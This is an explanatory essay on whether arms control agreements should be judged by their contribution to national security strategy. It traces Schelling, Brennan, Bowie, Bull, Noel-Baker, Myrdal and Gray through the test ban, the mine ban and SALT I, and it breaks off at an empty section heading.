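# Should arms control agreements be judged by what they contribute to national security strategy?

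## How arms control became part of military strategy

Arms control is any cooperation between potential enemies about their military forces. It can reduce the number of weapons but does not have to. Two states can agree on where to station missiles, which weapons to test or how to warn each other of an accident, and keep arsenals as large as before. Disarmament is a narrower idea, the reduction or abolition of weapons as a goal in itself. Public debate used the two words more or less interchangeably until about 1960, when a group of strategists, most of them American, distinguished them. They argued that limits on weapons are an instrument of security policy, and that an agreement is good if it serves a state's security strategy better than having no agreement would. This rule can be called the national-strategy standard. The strategists had nuclear weapons in mind, but proposals to limit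 the training or release of the most capable AI models now raise the same question of whether limits serve a state's security strategy.

### Disarmament before 1960

Governments had talked about abolishing weapons for decades and had rarely managed it. William Frye surveyed the record in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Soviet Union proposed total disarmament in 1927. A world disarmament conference opened in 1932 and later broke down, largely because France would not disarm until someone guaranteed its security. In June 1946 the United States put forward the Baruch Plan, under which it would destroy its atomic bombs and hand its atomic industry to an international authority, provided that every other country accepted the same treatment. Moscow refused. Stalin expected the authority's majority to side with Washington,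 and American scientists would have kept the knowledge of how to build a bomb while Soviet scientists could never lawfully acquire it. (Frye allowed that the Kremlin may simply have wanted a bomb of its own.)

Abolition depended on verification, which means checking that the other parties comply. By the early 1950s, both sides had produced so much bomb material that no inspectorate could trace it all. The French delegate Jules Moch was almost alone in saying so early on. The Soviet Union conceded the point in a plan of 10 May 1955, and later that year the United States announced that it no longer favoured eliminating atomic weapons. Michael Krepon, a historian of the field, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that Washington and Moscow still offered plans for general and complete disarmament, but deliberately put the steps in an order that the other would reject.

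Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, thought the problem was how people pictured the subject. His essay for the 1960 issue, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted by the journal as Schelling, 2005), describes a debate in which the "level" of armament could only go up, through the arms race, or down, through disarmament. The end point of disarmament was a world with no arms, or none outside an international police force, and advocates of a modest measure usually defended it as a step towards that. This made it natural to judge a proposal by how many weapons it removed.

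### Deterrence and the fear of surprise attack

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would make the attack not worthwhile. Donald Brennan, the mathematician who guest-edited the Daedalus issue, pointed out that the idea is an ordinary one, since a police officer walking a beat deters some crime and the Roman legions deterred some invaders. But failure had become far deadlier. Brennan cited a hypothetical attack, analysed for congressional hearings in 1959, in which 263 bombs killed an estimated 50 million Americans.

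Many people assumed that a handful of nuclear weapons would be enough to make attack unthinkable. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND Corporation analyst who had advised the American delegation at a conference on surprise attack, observed that this was true only if the ten bombs were certain to reach the attacker. Bombers parked on a known airfield may be destroyed before they can take off.

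Deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an enemy attack. Strategists used the term "second-strike force" for a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. Brennan used "first-strike force" for one that a surprise attack would largely destroy. Governments could protect their forces by encasing them in concrete, keeping them moving, or hiding them at sea.

Vulnerable forces endanger the country that owns them and also make war more likely. Suppose two governments both prefer peace, but both know that if war comes, the side that strikes first will suffer less. One receives an ambiguous radar warning. It doubts that the other wants war, but suspects that the other fears an attack and may strike for that reason alone. The other government can follow the same reasoning and guess that its rival is doing so. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined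 whether two entirely rational players could reason their way into war like this, as each one's fear of the other's fear multiplied a small initial risk. Under crisis stability, neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, so these fears do not build on each other.

Schelling argued that enemies had a reason to cooperate because an advantage in striking first endangers both sides, even when both have it. Each may therefore benefit from giving up some capacity for surprise attack if the other does the same. Such a bargain does not depend on good faith, and he thought it might even be easier to reach between governments that openly distrusted each other, citing despots who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass.

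Diplomats had already begun discussing such measures without fully recognizing their role in military strategy. The Soviet plan of May 1955 proposed inspectors at fixed ground posts to detect preparations for a surprise attack, and President Eisenhower responded that summer with "open skies", a plan for aerial inspection. According to Frye in Daedalus, talks in 1958 broke down because the Americans insisted that they be purely technical and the Soviets wanted them purely political. Officials still treated the subject as a form of disarmament. Schelling thought this was a mistake because the purpose of such measures was to preserve each side's retaliatory force.

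He also drew a less comfortable conclusion from the new reasoning. A weapon that can destroy cities but cannot hit the enemy's missiles counts as stabilising, because it is useless for a disarming first strike and very good for retaliation, yet a humanitarian would want to abolish it first.

### The work of 1960 and 1961

The American Academy ran two separate projects on arms control in 1960, and several people took part in both. One produced the Daedalus issue. Its editor, Gerald Holton, had decided late in 1959 that there was enough serious work to fill a volume, and on 20 and 21 May 1960 most of the contributors met privately with some forty other specialists to debate the drafts. Contributors were asked in their commissioning letters to treat arms control as one means of preventing nuclear war and improving national security. Holton recruited them to represent American points of view,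 partly because he thought no significant treaty could succeed without the approval of American policy advisers and the United States Senate. The contents were still mixed. Herman Kahn wrote about the hazards of the arms race, Edward Teller about openness, and Henry Kissinger about limited war, while the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament.

The other project was a summer study in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) lists Schelling, Brennan, the physicist Hans Bethe and the lawyer Louis Sohn among those present, and quotes from the study's little-read collected papers. In one of them, John Phelps warned that complete disarmament might leave the United States with little control over the situation, and that an arms race could not be counted on to settle down by itself. He preferred to stabilise deterrence by agreement. Schelling argued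 in the same discussion that if each side builds forces meant to destroy the other's weapons, every addition by one requires an addition by the other, and the race may have no limit. He thought the race had a chance to level off if forces were meant only for retaliation.

Morton Halperin, a young political scientist whom Schelling had brought to Harvard, kept pressing him to turn these ideas into a primer. The two published the result, *Strategy and arms control*, in 1961. That same year, Brennan published an enlarged collection of essays, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*, and in Britain Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, published *The Control of the Arms Race*. Bull defined arms control in much the same way, as military cooperation between antagonists, whether it serves only their own interests or interests that others share.

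These works quickly found readers. President Kennedy called the journal issue the "Bible" of the subject, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*. The Academy's history of its *Arms Control Projects* says that in the early 1970s much of the thinking behind arms control still rested on the work of 1960.

Schelling and Halperin used the term arms control for all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies that serve any of three objectives:

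- to make war less likely;
- to limit its scope and violence if it comes;
- to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy", in a passage that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints. They argued that relations between enemies are never pure conflict, because both sides lose if a war starts that neither wanted, and both waste money on weapons that merely cancel out. They gave arms control three objectives: making war less likely, limiting its scope and violence if it occurs, and reducing the burden of preparing for it. The strategist Bernard Brodie later disputed the first two, but Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center, calls the three objectives "canonical".

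On this view, the general planning a missile force and the diplomat negotiating a limit on it are doing the same job. The book concluded that the aims of arms control and those of national military strategy "should be substantially the same", a line that Arms Control Wonk quotes as the summary of the book's argument. Cooperation could happen without a treaty. Schelling counted the unwritten restraints that the two powers already observed, such as not jamming each other's military communications, and the suspension of nuclear tests then in force without a signed agreement.

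### Brennan's formula and Bowie's two questions

A definition tells a government what an agreement is for. It does not tell it whether to sign. Brennan proposed a test in his Daedalus essay: arms control should lower the dangers of existing armament policy "by a factor greater than the amount of risk" that the controls add. The wording mixes a ratio with a quantity, which is odd from a mathematician, but the plain sense is a subtraction. Let H₀ be the danger a country faces from armaments without the agreement, H₁ the danger from armaments that remains under it, and R the new danger that the agreement creates. The agreement is worth having if

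H₀ − H₁ > R.

The largest item in H₀ was nuclear war, whether by design, by accident or by escalation from a smaller conflict. Under R, Brennan listed secret production of forbidden weapons, inspection systems that an attacker might misuse to improve a surprise attack, and friction over the presence of foreign inspectors. Nobody could measure any of these, and he admitted that nobody would object to the formula until someone filled in the terms, comparing it to a general statement against sin. The formula is useful because it requires a treaty's enthusiasts to count the risks it creates and its sceptics to count the risks of carrying on without it.

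The formula also depends on what counts as security. If security means being stronger than the rival, no agreement can make both sides more secure, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Brennan instead measured security by each country's ability to guarantee its own survival. By that measure, the United States and the Soviet Union had both become much less secure since 1946, and both could become more secure at the same time.

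Robert Bowie, who directed Harvard's Center for International Affairs, turned the balance into two questions that each government must answer before it accepts a plan:

1. If everyone complies, how does the plan serve the country's security and other interests, compared with the situation without it?
2. If someone violates the plan, does the country run undue risks, again compared with the situation without it?

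Each question requires comparing an agreement with the baseline, the situation that would exist without one. If a government is considering giving up a promising new missile, the baseline is a future in which its rival probably has one too, rather than today's world plus its own missile. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee who wrote the issue's foreword, had spent years on American defence and had seen the Soviets match each advance. The only visible result was more destructive weapons on both sides. The baseline includes the costs of that competition and its chances of war. It also includes the chance that one side achieves a breakthrough and escapes the stalemate. Bowie thought a government should weigh that chance against the dangers of an unrestricted race.

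Bowie divided his second question into four parts: how likely it was that a party could evade the limits without prompt detection, how badly that would upset the military balance, whether and how fast the others could restore it, and what the violator would lose if caught. Together these describe the danger of breakout, which means leaving or violating a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. The answers depend on how many weapons remain, because a few hidden missiles change little when both sides keep large forces but could be decisive when both have almost none. Bowie accepted imperfect inspection as long as it was good enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

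An acceptable plan has to satisfy every party on both questions. Bowie argued that no international body could force the United States or the Soviet Union to obey, and he would not rely on promises. An agreement would therefore last only as long as each government believed it was better off with it than without it, so an American negotiator had to work through the Soviet answers as well as his own. A treaty that served the United States very well but left the Soviet Union worse off than no treaty would fail by American standards too, because Moscow would evade it or withdraw. Bowie was even inclined to let any party withdraw at short notice and without giving a reason, to remind everyone that the agreement depended on each party's continued interest in it.

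### Why more weapons can be safer

The break with the older standard is clearest in a case where the old and new standards give opposite answers. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers a treaty that caps each side's missiles. He begins with the number that must survive a first strike for retaliation to be terrible enough to deter the attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that a defender needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile in a fixed site. If the treaty allows 200 missiles a side, an attacker who fires one at each site leaves about 100. The defender has no margin, and a slight improvement in the attacker's accuracy removes the deterrent. Both governments know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first. If the treaty allows 400 a side, an attacker who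 fires everything leaves about 200. To get down to 100, he would need two missiles for each site, or 800, which is twice his allowance. At 800 a side, he would need three for each site, or 2,400. In general, an attacker facing N missiles needs N × log₂(N/100) of his own. This number grows faster than N, so the treaty that allows more missiles is safer.

The kind of weapon can matter more than the number. If each side replaced its 200 exposed missiles with 300 aboard submarines that the other side could not find, a disarmer would count 50% more missiles. But a first strike would destroy almost none of them, so a president who received an ambiguous warning could wait before responding. Schelling used missile submarines as an example of a stable weapon, and added that their smaller warheads and possibly poorer accuracy made them less of a threat to the other side's retaliatory force. Brennan's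 formula favours the larger force here because H₁ falls a long way and R hardly rises. Bowie's questions lead to the same result for both parties.

The safer force may well cost more. Schelling expected that a slow-reacting, well-protected missile force, with good communications to prevent accidents, could require a sharp increase in the defence budget, and Bowie warned that stability and economy would not always go together. Schelling and Halperin's first objective, reducing the risk of war, can therefore conflict with their third, reducing the cost of preparing for it, and their definition gives no rule for deciding how much extra spending a given reduction in risk is worth.

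Weapons are also difficult to classify as safe or dangerous. A submarine that is hard to find can get close to an enemy coast and fire with almost no warning, so whether to welcome it depends on which ability matters more. Schelling admitted that experts would disagree about such cases and that their answers would go out of date. For example, a satellite that gives warning of an attack may later help an attacker choose targets.

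## Choosing what to judge an agreement by

Robert Bowie expected an arms agreement to last only as long as every party believed it was better off with it than without it. That is a prediction about how governments behave, whereas the national-strategy standard is a value judgement that an agreement is good only so far as it serves a state's security strategy. The two ideas sound alike, and the 1960 writers moved between them without remarking on it. Some of the doctrine's best critics accepted the prediction but rejected the value judgement.

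### A prediction and a value judgement

Brennan's formula can express both claims. Let gᵢ be country i's gain in safety from an agreement, meaning the fall in danger from armaments minus the new danger that the agreement creates. The prediction is that an agreement survives only if gᵢ > 0 for every party, or at least only if every party thinks so. The value judgement is that an American should call the agreement good if and only if g for the United States is above zero. Because the prediction is about which agreements survive, not which are good, the value judgement follows from it only with a further premise, for instance that a government owes nothing to anyone but its own citizens. The critics dispute that premise.

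Price-fixing illustrates this gap. Two airlines that secretly agree on fares will keep to the deal only while both profit from it, since no court will enforce it. Nobody judges price-fixing by how much the airlines profit, because passengers pay for it. Similarly, an arms agreement may have a positive g for both signatories and a negative g for a country that took no part in the talks.

The prediction still matters to people who judge agreements by some other standard, because it limits what they can hope for. If a campaigner cares only about civilian deaths and believes the prediction, she should press for the agreement that would save the most civilians among those that governments would keep. She has no reason to rank those agreements by what they do for anybody's strategy.

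Brad Roberts directs a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In an essay in Albertson's *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment* (2024), he says he thinks arms control can revive only if Moscow, Beijing and Washington each judge that a new deal advances their interests equitably. Many Western experts expect a shared fear of instability to lead Russia and China to accept arms control. Roberts does not, and he thinks waiting for that to happen may do harm.

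Some evidence counts against the prediction. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, complains that the United States keeps agreements to the letter while its adversaries ignore them, and that it avoids even weapons programmes that would violate only an agreement's "spirit". The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear tests, yet the United States has observed its terms ever since. If Dodge is right that this restraint harms the United States, then at least one great power keeps limits that do not serve it, and the prediction fails as a general law.

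A defender can answer that American officials believed the restraint served them. This turns the prediction into a claim about beliefs, and officials may believe that a treaty serves them for many reasons, including respect for law and the wishes of voters. If "interest" covers whatever a government chooses, the prediction no longer rules anything out. It is probably true that governments seldom keep a limit once they think it leaves them exposed to a rival, but that is a more modest prediction.

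The value judgement needs its own defence, and a decent one is that officials act on behalf of other people. A negotiator is like a trustee. Her clients bear the consequences of her decisions, so she should not give away their safety to benefit strangers. If the negotiators on both sides accept only what makes their own people safer, any agreement they reach will make the people of both countries safer. This reasoning works well for a treaty whose effects stop at the parties' borders, but it does not protect other countries. A trustee's duty also has limits, since she may not poison a neighbour's well to save her clients money. The argument therefore gives officials a good reason to check national security first, but not to treat it as the only thing that makes an agreement good.

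### What the strategists wanted

Schelling and Halperin wrote in 1961 that the aims of arms control and of military strategy *should* be substantially the same. They were therefore setting a standard for strategy as well as for treaties. They would not have accepted an agreement just because it helped a government whose strategy was to start and win a nuclear war. Their three objectives, the first of which was a lower chance of war, are things that people in the rival country also want. So their doctrine judged agreements by national strategy, but the aims it set for that strategy were largely shared by both sides.

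In Bell and Thatcher's *Remembering Hedley* (2008), Robert Ayson traces this to Schelling's training in economics. Schelling had studied bargaining in markets with only a few sellers, who compete but share an interest in not ruining one another. He thought the two superpowers were in a similar position and could find limits to observe, even with little shared history and no trust.

The strategic view still has defenders, partly because of what happened when governments let the connection between arms control and strategy lapse. Michael Albertson, a former American official who edited the Livermore essays, describes how specialists in nuclear, conventional, chemical and biological weapons drifted apart after the Cold War, and away from the people who planned deterrence. In 1999 the United States dissolved the one agency that had covered the whole field. Arms control officials cited legal obligations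 while deterrence planners cited security requirements, and treaties that had lost their wider support began to collapse. Albertson wants arms control and deterrence to be planned together again. Roberts goes a little further and wants a strategy for stability in which arms control may play a supporting part.

Anna Péczeli, also at Livermore, applies the idea to newer weapons. In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024), she argues that governments should leave most of their development unrestricted and restrain the uses most likely to start a war by mistake. Governments might promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems, and deter cheating by threatening to respond in kind. They might also keep their satellites a minimum distance from the other side's high-altitude warning satellites; researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have suggested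 700 kilometres. Neither measure removes any weapons, but both lower the chance that a government in a crisis will think its rival is about to disable its warning or command systems.

Péczeli reports that advocates today also see arms control as a way to "preserve a favorable balance in military capabilities", and that great powers have often used it to lock in an advantage. This is not what Brennan meant by security, and two rivals cannot both hold the favourable balance. If American officials judge a limit by the lead it preserves, Russian officials who judge in the same way will refuse it or want a lead in something else in return. Bowie's prediction therefore counts against judging agreements between rivals by the advantage they secure. A lead over third countries is easier to agree on because those countries take no part in the negotiations.

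### Disarmament as the better defence

Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician and Quaker who had worked for the League of Nations, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959. He objected morally to governments' threats to kill tens of millions of people who bore no responsibility for the quarrel, but much of his case for disarmament was about national security, the strategists' own concern. In his Nobel lecture, *Peace and the Arms Race* (1959), he claimed that for every nation disarmament is "the safest and most practicable system of defense".

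Noel-Baker's main example was the Dreadnought, a battleship powerful enough to defeat anything in the German navy. Britain decided to build it in 1905 so that Germany would give up competing at sea. The ship made 28 German battleships and armoured cruisers obsolete, but Germany then built Dreadnoughts of its own, which made 83 British ships obsolete. Britain had started with an enormous margin over the German, Austrian and Italian fleets combined. By the Battle of Jutland, it outnumbered Germany by only two to one in ships that were not obsolete. Noel-Baker argued that a treaty would have defended Britain better than the Dreadnought did.

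Noel-Baker was disputing the baseline. He accepted that agreements should be judged by whether they leave a country safer, but thought that strategists underrated the danger of carrying on without them. He reasoned the same way about hidden bombs. He agreed that no instrument could find a secret stockpile, so he proposed to make any such stockpile useless by abolishing bombers and missiles, disbanding the forces needed for aggression and inspecting everything else. He conceded that some risk (Brennan's R) would remain, but judged it far smaller than the risk (H₀) of an arms race that might put nuclear weapons in a dozen countries within ten years.

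Noel-Baker broke with the strategists over partial measures. He thought it made no sense to talk of disarming unless people believed that all war could be abolished, and he expected small steps to fail unless they belonged to a general treaty. He quoted Lloyd George on the danger of trying to leap a chasm in two jumps. In *Mit der Bombe leben?* ("Live with the bomb?"), a 1962 article for a German trade-union monthly, he attacked the new doctrine by name. He thought stable deterrence an illusion because nothing stays stable while military research continues. His lecture put British spending on that research at under £6 million in 1938 and £210 million in 1959. He jeered that if the arms controllers meant what they said, they should give the Russians the secrets of the Polaris and Minuteman missiles and shut down Western intelligence services, so that the Soviet deterrent would be as safe as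 the American one.

The jibe was closer to the doctrine than he seems to have realised. Roberts repeats Schelling's recollection that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were making their forces invulnerable, because they would consider attacking only if they feared being attacked. Nobody handed over blueprints, but McNamara accepted the logic. Noel-Baker's worry about research is harder to dismiss, and Schelling expected his own judgements about particular weapons to go out of date. But scientific knowledge would survive disarmament, and a breakthrough would matter most when both sides had almost no weapons, as Bowie's hidden missiles would.

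Noel-Baker also thought the matter was already settled, because the United States and the Soviet Union had jointly declared in 1961 that they were negotiating towards general and complete disarmament. He took the declaration as sincere, but according to Krepon, each side had designed its plan so that the other would reject it.

### Hedley Bull and the test ban

In 1956 Noel-Baker hired Hedley Bull, an Australian in his twenties who taught at the London School of Economics, as his assistant. According to Robert O'Neill, another contributor to Bell and Thatcher's volume, Bull went through the records of the disarmament conferences of the 1930s to see whether the conferences had brought the powers closer together. He found that their differences had stayed wide and grown as tension rose in Europe and East Asia. Bull and Noel-Baker parted in 1957. In 1959, the year Noel-Baker won the Nobel Prize,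 Bull published a long and severe review of his book.

Bull objected that Noel-Baker had reversed cause and effect. He argued that political conflict leads states to arm, so peace has to come mainly through political settlement. Krepon (2012), in *Hedley Bull*, quotes his conclusion that arms races arise from political conflicts "and subside with them". Bull also did not want the world authority that Noel-Baker hoped for. He feared that it would be oppressive, and preferred several centres of power even if that meant occasional wars. Noel-Baker's answer on causes was that the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, had said in 1909 that the naval race had itself become the largest single source of European tension. Bull accepted some of this, since he held that certain kinds and deployments of weapons can make a decision for war more likely.

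Up to this point Bull sounds like Schelling, and in 1983 he still listed the need to fit arms control into a state's overall security policy as one of the field's founding ideas. But the two wanted different things from a stable relationship. Schelling called almost any settled pattern of behaviour stable, and once told Ayson that even the steady killing on the Western Front in the First World War qualified. Bull called such a pattern disorder. He used "order" to mean an arrangement that promotes certain goals of social life, so he had to ask whose goals a given arrangement promoted.

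He put the question to a real treaty in *Bombs and Balances* (1963), an article about the limited test ban that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had just concluded in Moscow. The treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The verdict on it changes with the group of people whose security counts:

- **One state's.** The ban was good for the United States. McNamara defended it to the Senate on the ground that it preserved American nuclear superiority.
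- **Both rivals'.** It was good for both, and Bull thought it the most substantial easing of tension between them since the Cold War began.
- **Allies'.** Britain kept its place among the nuclear powers. France and China, which wanted nuclear weapons of their own, faced a costlier and slower route to them, and relations between each superpower and its difficult ally got worse.
- **Everyone's.** People everywhere would breathe less fallout. But they would also live under an arrangement that two powers had designed for themselves while others were rising.

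Bull took the complaints of the excluded countries seriously. The United States had carried out 259 tests, the Soviet Union 126 and Britain 21, and the excluded countries complained that these three recognized that testing polluted the air just as new competitors appeared. De Gaulle would have preferred to start by abolishing nuclear delivery vehicles, where France was weakest. China proposed a general prohibition. Any amendment to the treaty required a majority that included all three original parties, so each of them could veto it.

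The nuclear powers could reply that every order is somebody's order and that any order is better than none. Bull thought this argument respectable but unlikely to convince the states that order left out. The nuclear powers had two other ways to bring those states in. They could make so little use of their weapons, perhaps by promising never to use them first, that being without them hardly mattered, or they could use coercion. Some Americans had even suggested joining the Soviet Union in an attack on Chinese nuclear installations and a blockade of French testing grounds. Bull expected such measures to delay the newcomers at most, and to harden their resolve. He saw at least four major centres of power emerging, and thought an order in which only two of them had a stake would not suit such a world.

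This argument extends Bowie's prediction from the parties to anyone strong enough to upset the agreement. An American official with no concern for France could accept it, because a treaty that France will wreck is worth less to the United States. But the argument doesn't cover countries too weak to wreck a treaty, and to count their safety, one has to hold that it matters in itself. Bull moved toward that view over the years. His 1976 article "Arms Control and World Order" examined how the superpowers' agreements related to the wider order of states, and O'Neill recalls that by then Indian scholars had impressed Bull with their case for reforming the international system.

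A strategist can reasonably reply to Bull that no one is accountable for world order. An American president who signs a bad treaty faces American voters, but no comparable body can punish a government for misjudging the good of mankind. A government that claims to judge by everyone's interests is also likely to find that they resemble its own. In 1963, for example, the three sponsors of the test ban presented it as consistent with the interests of all nations. The national standard is narrower, but outsiders can more easily check whether a government has applied it honestly.

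### Myrdal and the countries outside

Alva Myrdal ran Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and represented a country with no nuclear weapons and no alliance in the negotiations. She came away believing that the two superpowers were on the same side. She had already set out much of her thinking in lectures published as *New Roads to Disarmament* (1967), and it became a book, *The Game of Disarmament*, in 1976. In *Prizes*, Time's article about her 1982 Nobel award, she dismissed the years of talks as "a kind of occupational therapy" for everyone else. Kirkus Reviews quoted her description of the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, as "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race". A scholarly review of the book did not accept all of her analysis but agreed that the questions she raised affect the security of non-aligned countries as much as that of the superpowers.

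Myrdal's Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (1982), includes a strategic argument for limiting nuclear weapons. Around 1960, General Maxwell Taylor had advised President Kennedy that 100 to 200 long-range missiles would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. Later estimates settled at about 400. Myrdal thought any missiles beyond that were wasteful and made the balance less stable, and she wanted a freeze as a first step. She also thought a small country was safer without nuclear weapons because it was less likely to be drawn into the great powers' quarrels.

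Four hundred missiles are enough only if enough of them would survive an attack, which depends on how exposed they are and how many missiles the attacker has. Myrdal's totals therefore do not settle whether a force is large enough. But once much of a force is at sea and hard to find, her objection is strong, and the national-strategy standard itself supports it.

The other reply is that the critics had too little power. According to O'Neill, Bull thought governments would not change course on such a vital matter to please critics who had nothing to trade. That prediction may be right, but it does not answer Myrdal's claim that Swedes have as much right as Americans to be safe. She openly based that claim on ethics, describing her philosophy of life as "one of ethics" and calling war murder. She also found something a small country could do. Sweden paid for a seismological station at Hagfors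 that could detect very small underground tests, and published the results so that the world did not have to rely on the superpowers' word.

### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, thought the whole idea of arms control was misconceived, and titled his 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. According to the book's description in LibraryCat, a library catalogue, he argued that the more reason states have to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons, which he called the arms control paradox. Where hostility is low, states will sign, but they were unlikely to fight anyway. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) sums up the paradox by saying that arms control "works best when least needed".

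Gray's argument is very strong when hostility is extremely low or high, and less strong in between. Suppose, as a toy model, that hostility h runs from 0 to 1, the need for an agreement equals h, and the willingness to make one equals 1 − h. The benefit is their product, h(1 − h). As Gray says, it is zero between close friends and between states bent on war, but it rises to ¼ at h = ½. So the paradox does not show that arms control must fail. The size of the benefit depends on how quickly willingness drops as hostility rises. If willingness falls as (1 − h)⁴, the benefit never gets above about 0.08, and Gray is nearly right in practice.

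Schelling's whole theory concerns the middle of that range, where rivals have reasons both to fight and to hold back. Their willingness to reach agreements may even rise with danger, because both governments fear the same accident. The test ban, for example, came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Roberts suggests that 1972 to 1990, when the rivalry was still serious, might count as a golden age for agreements and talks on stability, though he admits that some people in both countries wanted to escape mutual deterrence altogether.

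Dodge reads the record very differently. She has Gray's thesis in mind, and Keith Payne's foreword ranks her study alongside Gray's books. Dodge and Gray argue that hostile authoritarian states arm to achieve political goals and will not sign away the weapons they need for them. In their view, such states negotiate to hold back the American programmes they fear most, and cheat when a limit becomes inconvenient. The US government is then reluctant to admit the cheating because it has told the public that the talks themselves improve relations. Dodge points out that after the Cold War the United States stopped nuclear testing and almost stopped modernising its forces, and that no adversary did the same.

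That last example involved largely unilateral restraint. It is good evidence against the hope that others will copy a generous example, but weak evidence against a bargain in which each side gives something up. The growth in Soviet warheads after the agreements of 1972, which she also cites, proves only that the agreements did not stop it. To show that they harmed the United States, she would need to compare the outcome with the Soviet force that would have existed without them. The charge about cheating is more damaging, since it bears directly on Bowie's second question.

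Payne and Dodge are hostile to arms control, but they accept the national-strategy standard. They apply the same test as Schelling and Halperin, with a harsher view of the rival and more weight on advantage, and conclude that most agreements fail it. Payne complains that Washington attends to the process and neglects how agreements affect relative power. He wants a "red team", a group assigned to look for faults, to examine American negotiating positions before officials commit to them. Supporters of arms control could accept that proposal without changing their views.

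### Bans that rest on harm to people

Another kind of treaty is based on the harm that weapons do to their victims. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Its supporters argued that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child and may keep killing for decades after a war ends. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a majority of the world's governments adopted in 2017, is based on similar reasoning about weapons whose effects would cross borders and overwhelm any medical service. Myrdal had made the medical point in her Nobel lecture, citing doctors from East and West who found that even rich countries could not care for the wounded. Neither treaty makes its prohibition depend on whether it improves a party's military position. On this view, some harms are too grave for a strategic gain to excuse, much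 as no military advantage excuses torture.

One of the sharpest objections comes from Noel-Baker, an advocate of disarmament. He was a student when the Hague conference of 1907 produced rules against poison gas, the bombardment of undefended towns and attacks on civilians. In April 1915 he was at Ypres for the first great gas attack. By 1918, he wrote, the belligerents had broken all the rules. He concluded that states at war will use whatever weapons they have, and that only the abolition of war would protect anyone.

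Strategists object that the states that matter most stay out of these treaties. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Strategists also argue that if nuclear weapons prevent great wars, removing them could kill more people than it saves. Bull made a version of this point in 1959, arguing against Noel-Baker that making war less frightful would make it more likely.

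Supporters of the bans reply that a prohibition can change what people regard as acceptable, including people whose governments never sign. Péczeli, though she writes as a strategist, allows that norms with influential champions may spread in this way and become institutions over time. That would be slow, and fear can reverse it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The withdrawals support Bowie's prediction, since five governments gave up a limit that they thought left them exposed. But they do not show that the ban was a bad one, because mines injure civilians whether or not the government that laid them had good strategic reasons.

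### Where the standards give opposite verdicts

Disagreement is clearest over agreements that make two rivals safer by letting each keep, or even enlarge, the forces that could destroy the other. One example is the swap described earlier, in which each side replaces its exposed missiles with a larger number aboard submarines. By the national-strategy standard, this is a good agreement for both sides. Noel-Baker would have called it another round of the arms race, certain to fail when somebody learned to find submarines. Myrdal could have pointed out that each side already had enough missiles and was adding more. Bull would probably have approved if it lowered the risk of nuclear war, and then asked how it affected everyone else. Gray would not have objected to its purpose, but would have questioned how likely the two sides were to agree to it on equal terms.

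Whether a humanitarian should support the swap depends on her moral views. In an invented example, nuclear war has a 2% chance of happening over some period without the swap, and would kill 100 million people. With the swap, the chance falls to 1%, but the larger forces would kill 120 million. Expected deaths fall from 2 million to 1.2 million, so a humanitarian who wants the fewest expected deaths should support the agreement, even though it adds weapons and leaves them aimed at cities. One who thinks threatening cities is wrong in itself should oppose it whatever the estimates.

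A ban on mines can divide people the other way round. A country with a long border and a dangerous neighbour may reject the ban on strategic grounds because it thinks minefields help deter an invasion. If the minefields would prevent a war, someone who judges the ban by expected deaths has to weigh the lives saved against the farmers and children the mines will later kill, and may also oppose the ban. Someone who objects to any weapon that kills soldiers and civilians indiscriminately will still support it.

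## Stating what a limit is for: the ABM Treaty and SALT I

Officials who agree that a treaty should be judged by what it contributes to national strategy can still disagree about the treaty if they disagree about the strategy. American officials were divided over strategy in 1969, as they prepared for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. Some wanted a nuclear balance in which neither side could gain by attacking, while others wanted the United States to be ahead. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow and signed the two agreements the talks had produced, a permanent treaty on defences against ballistic missiles (the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or ABM Treaty) and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. Together the agreements are known as SALT I.

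### The same cut under two strategies

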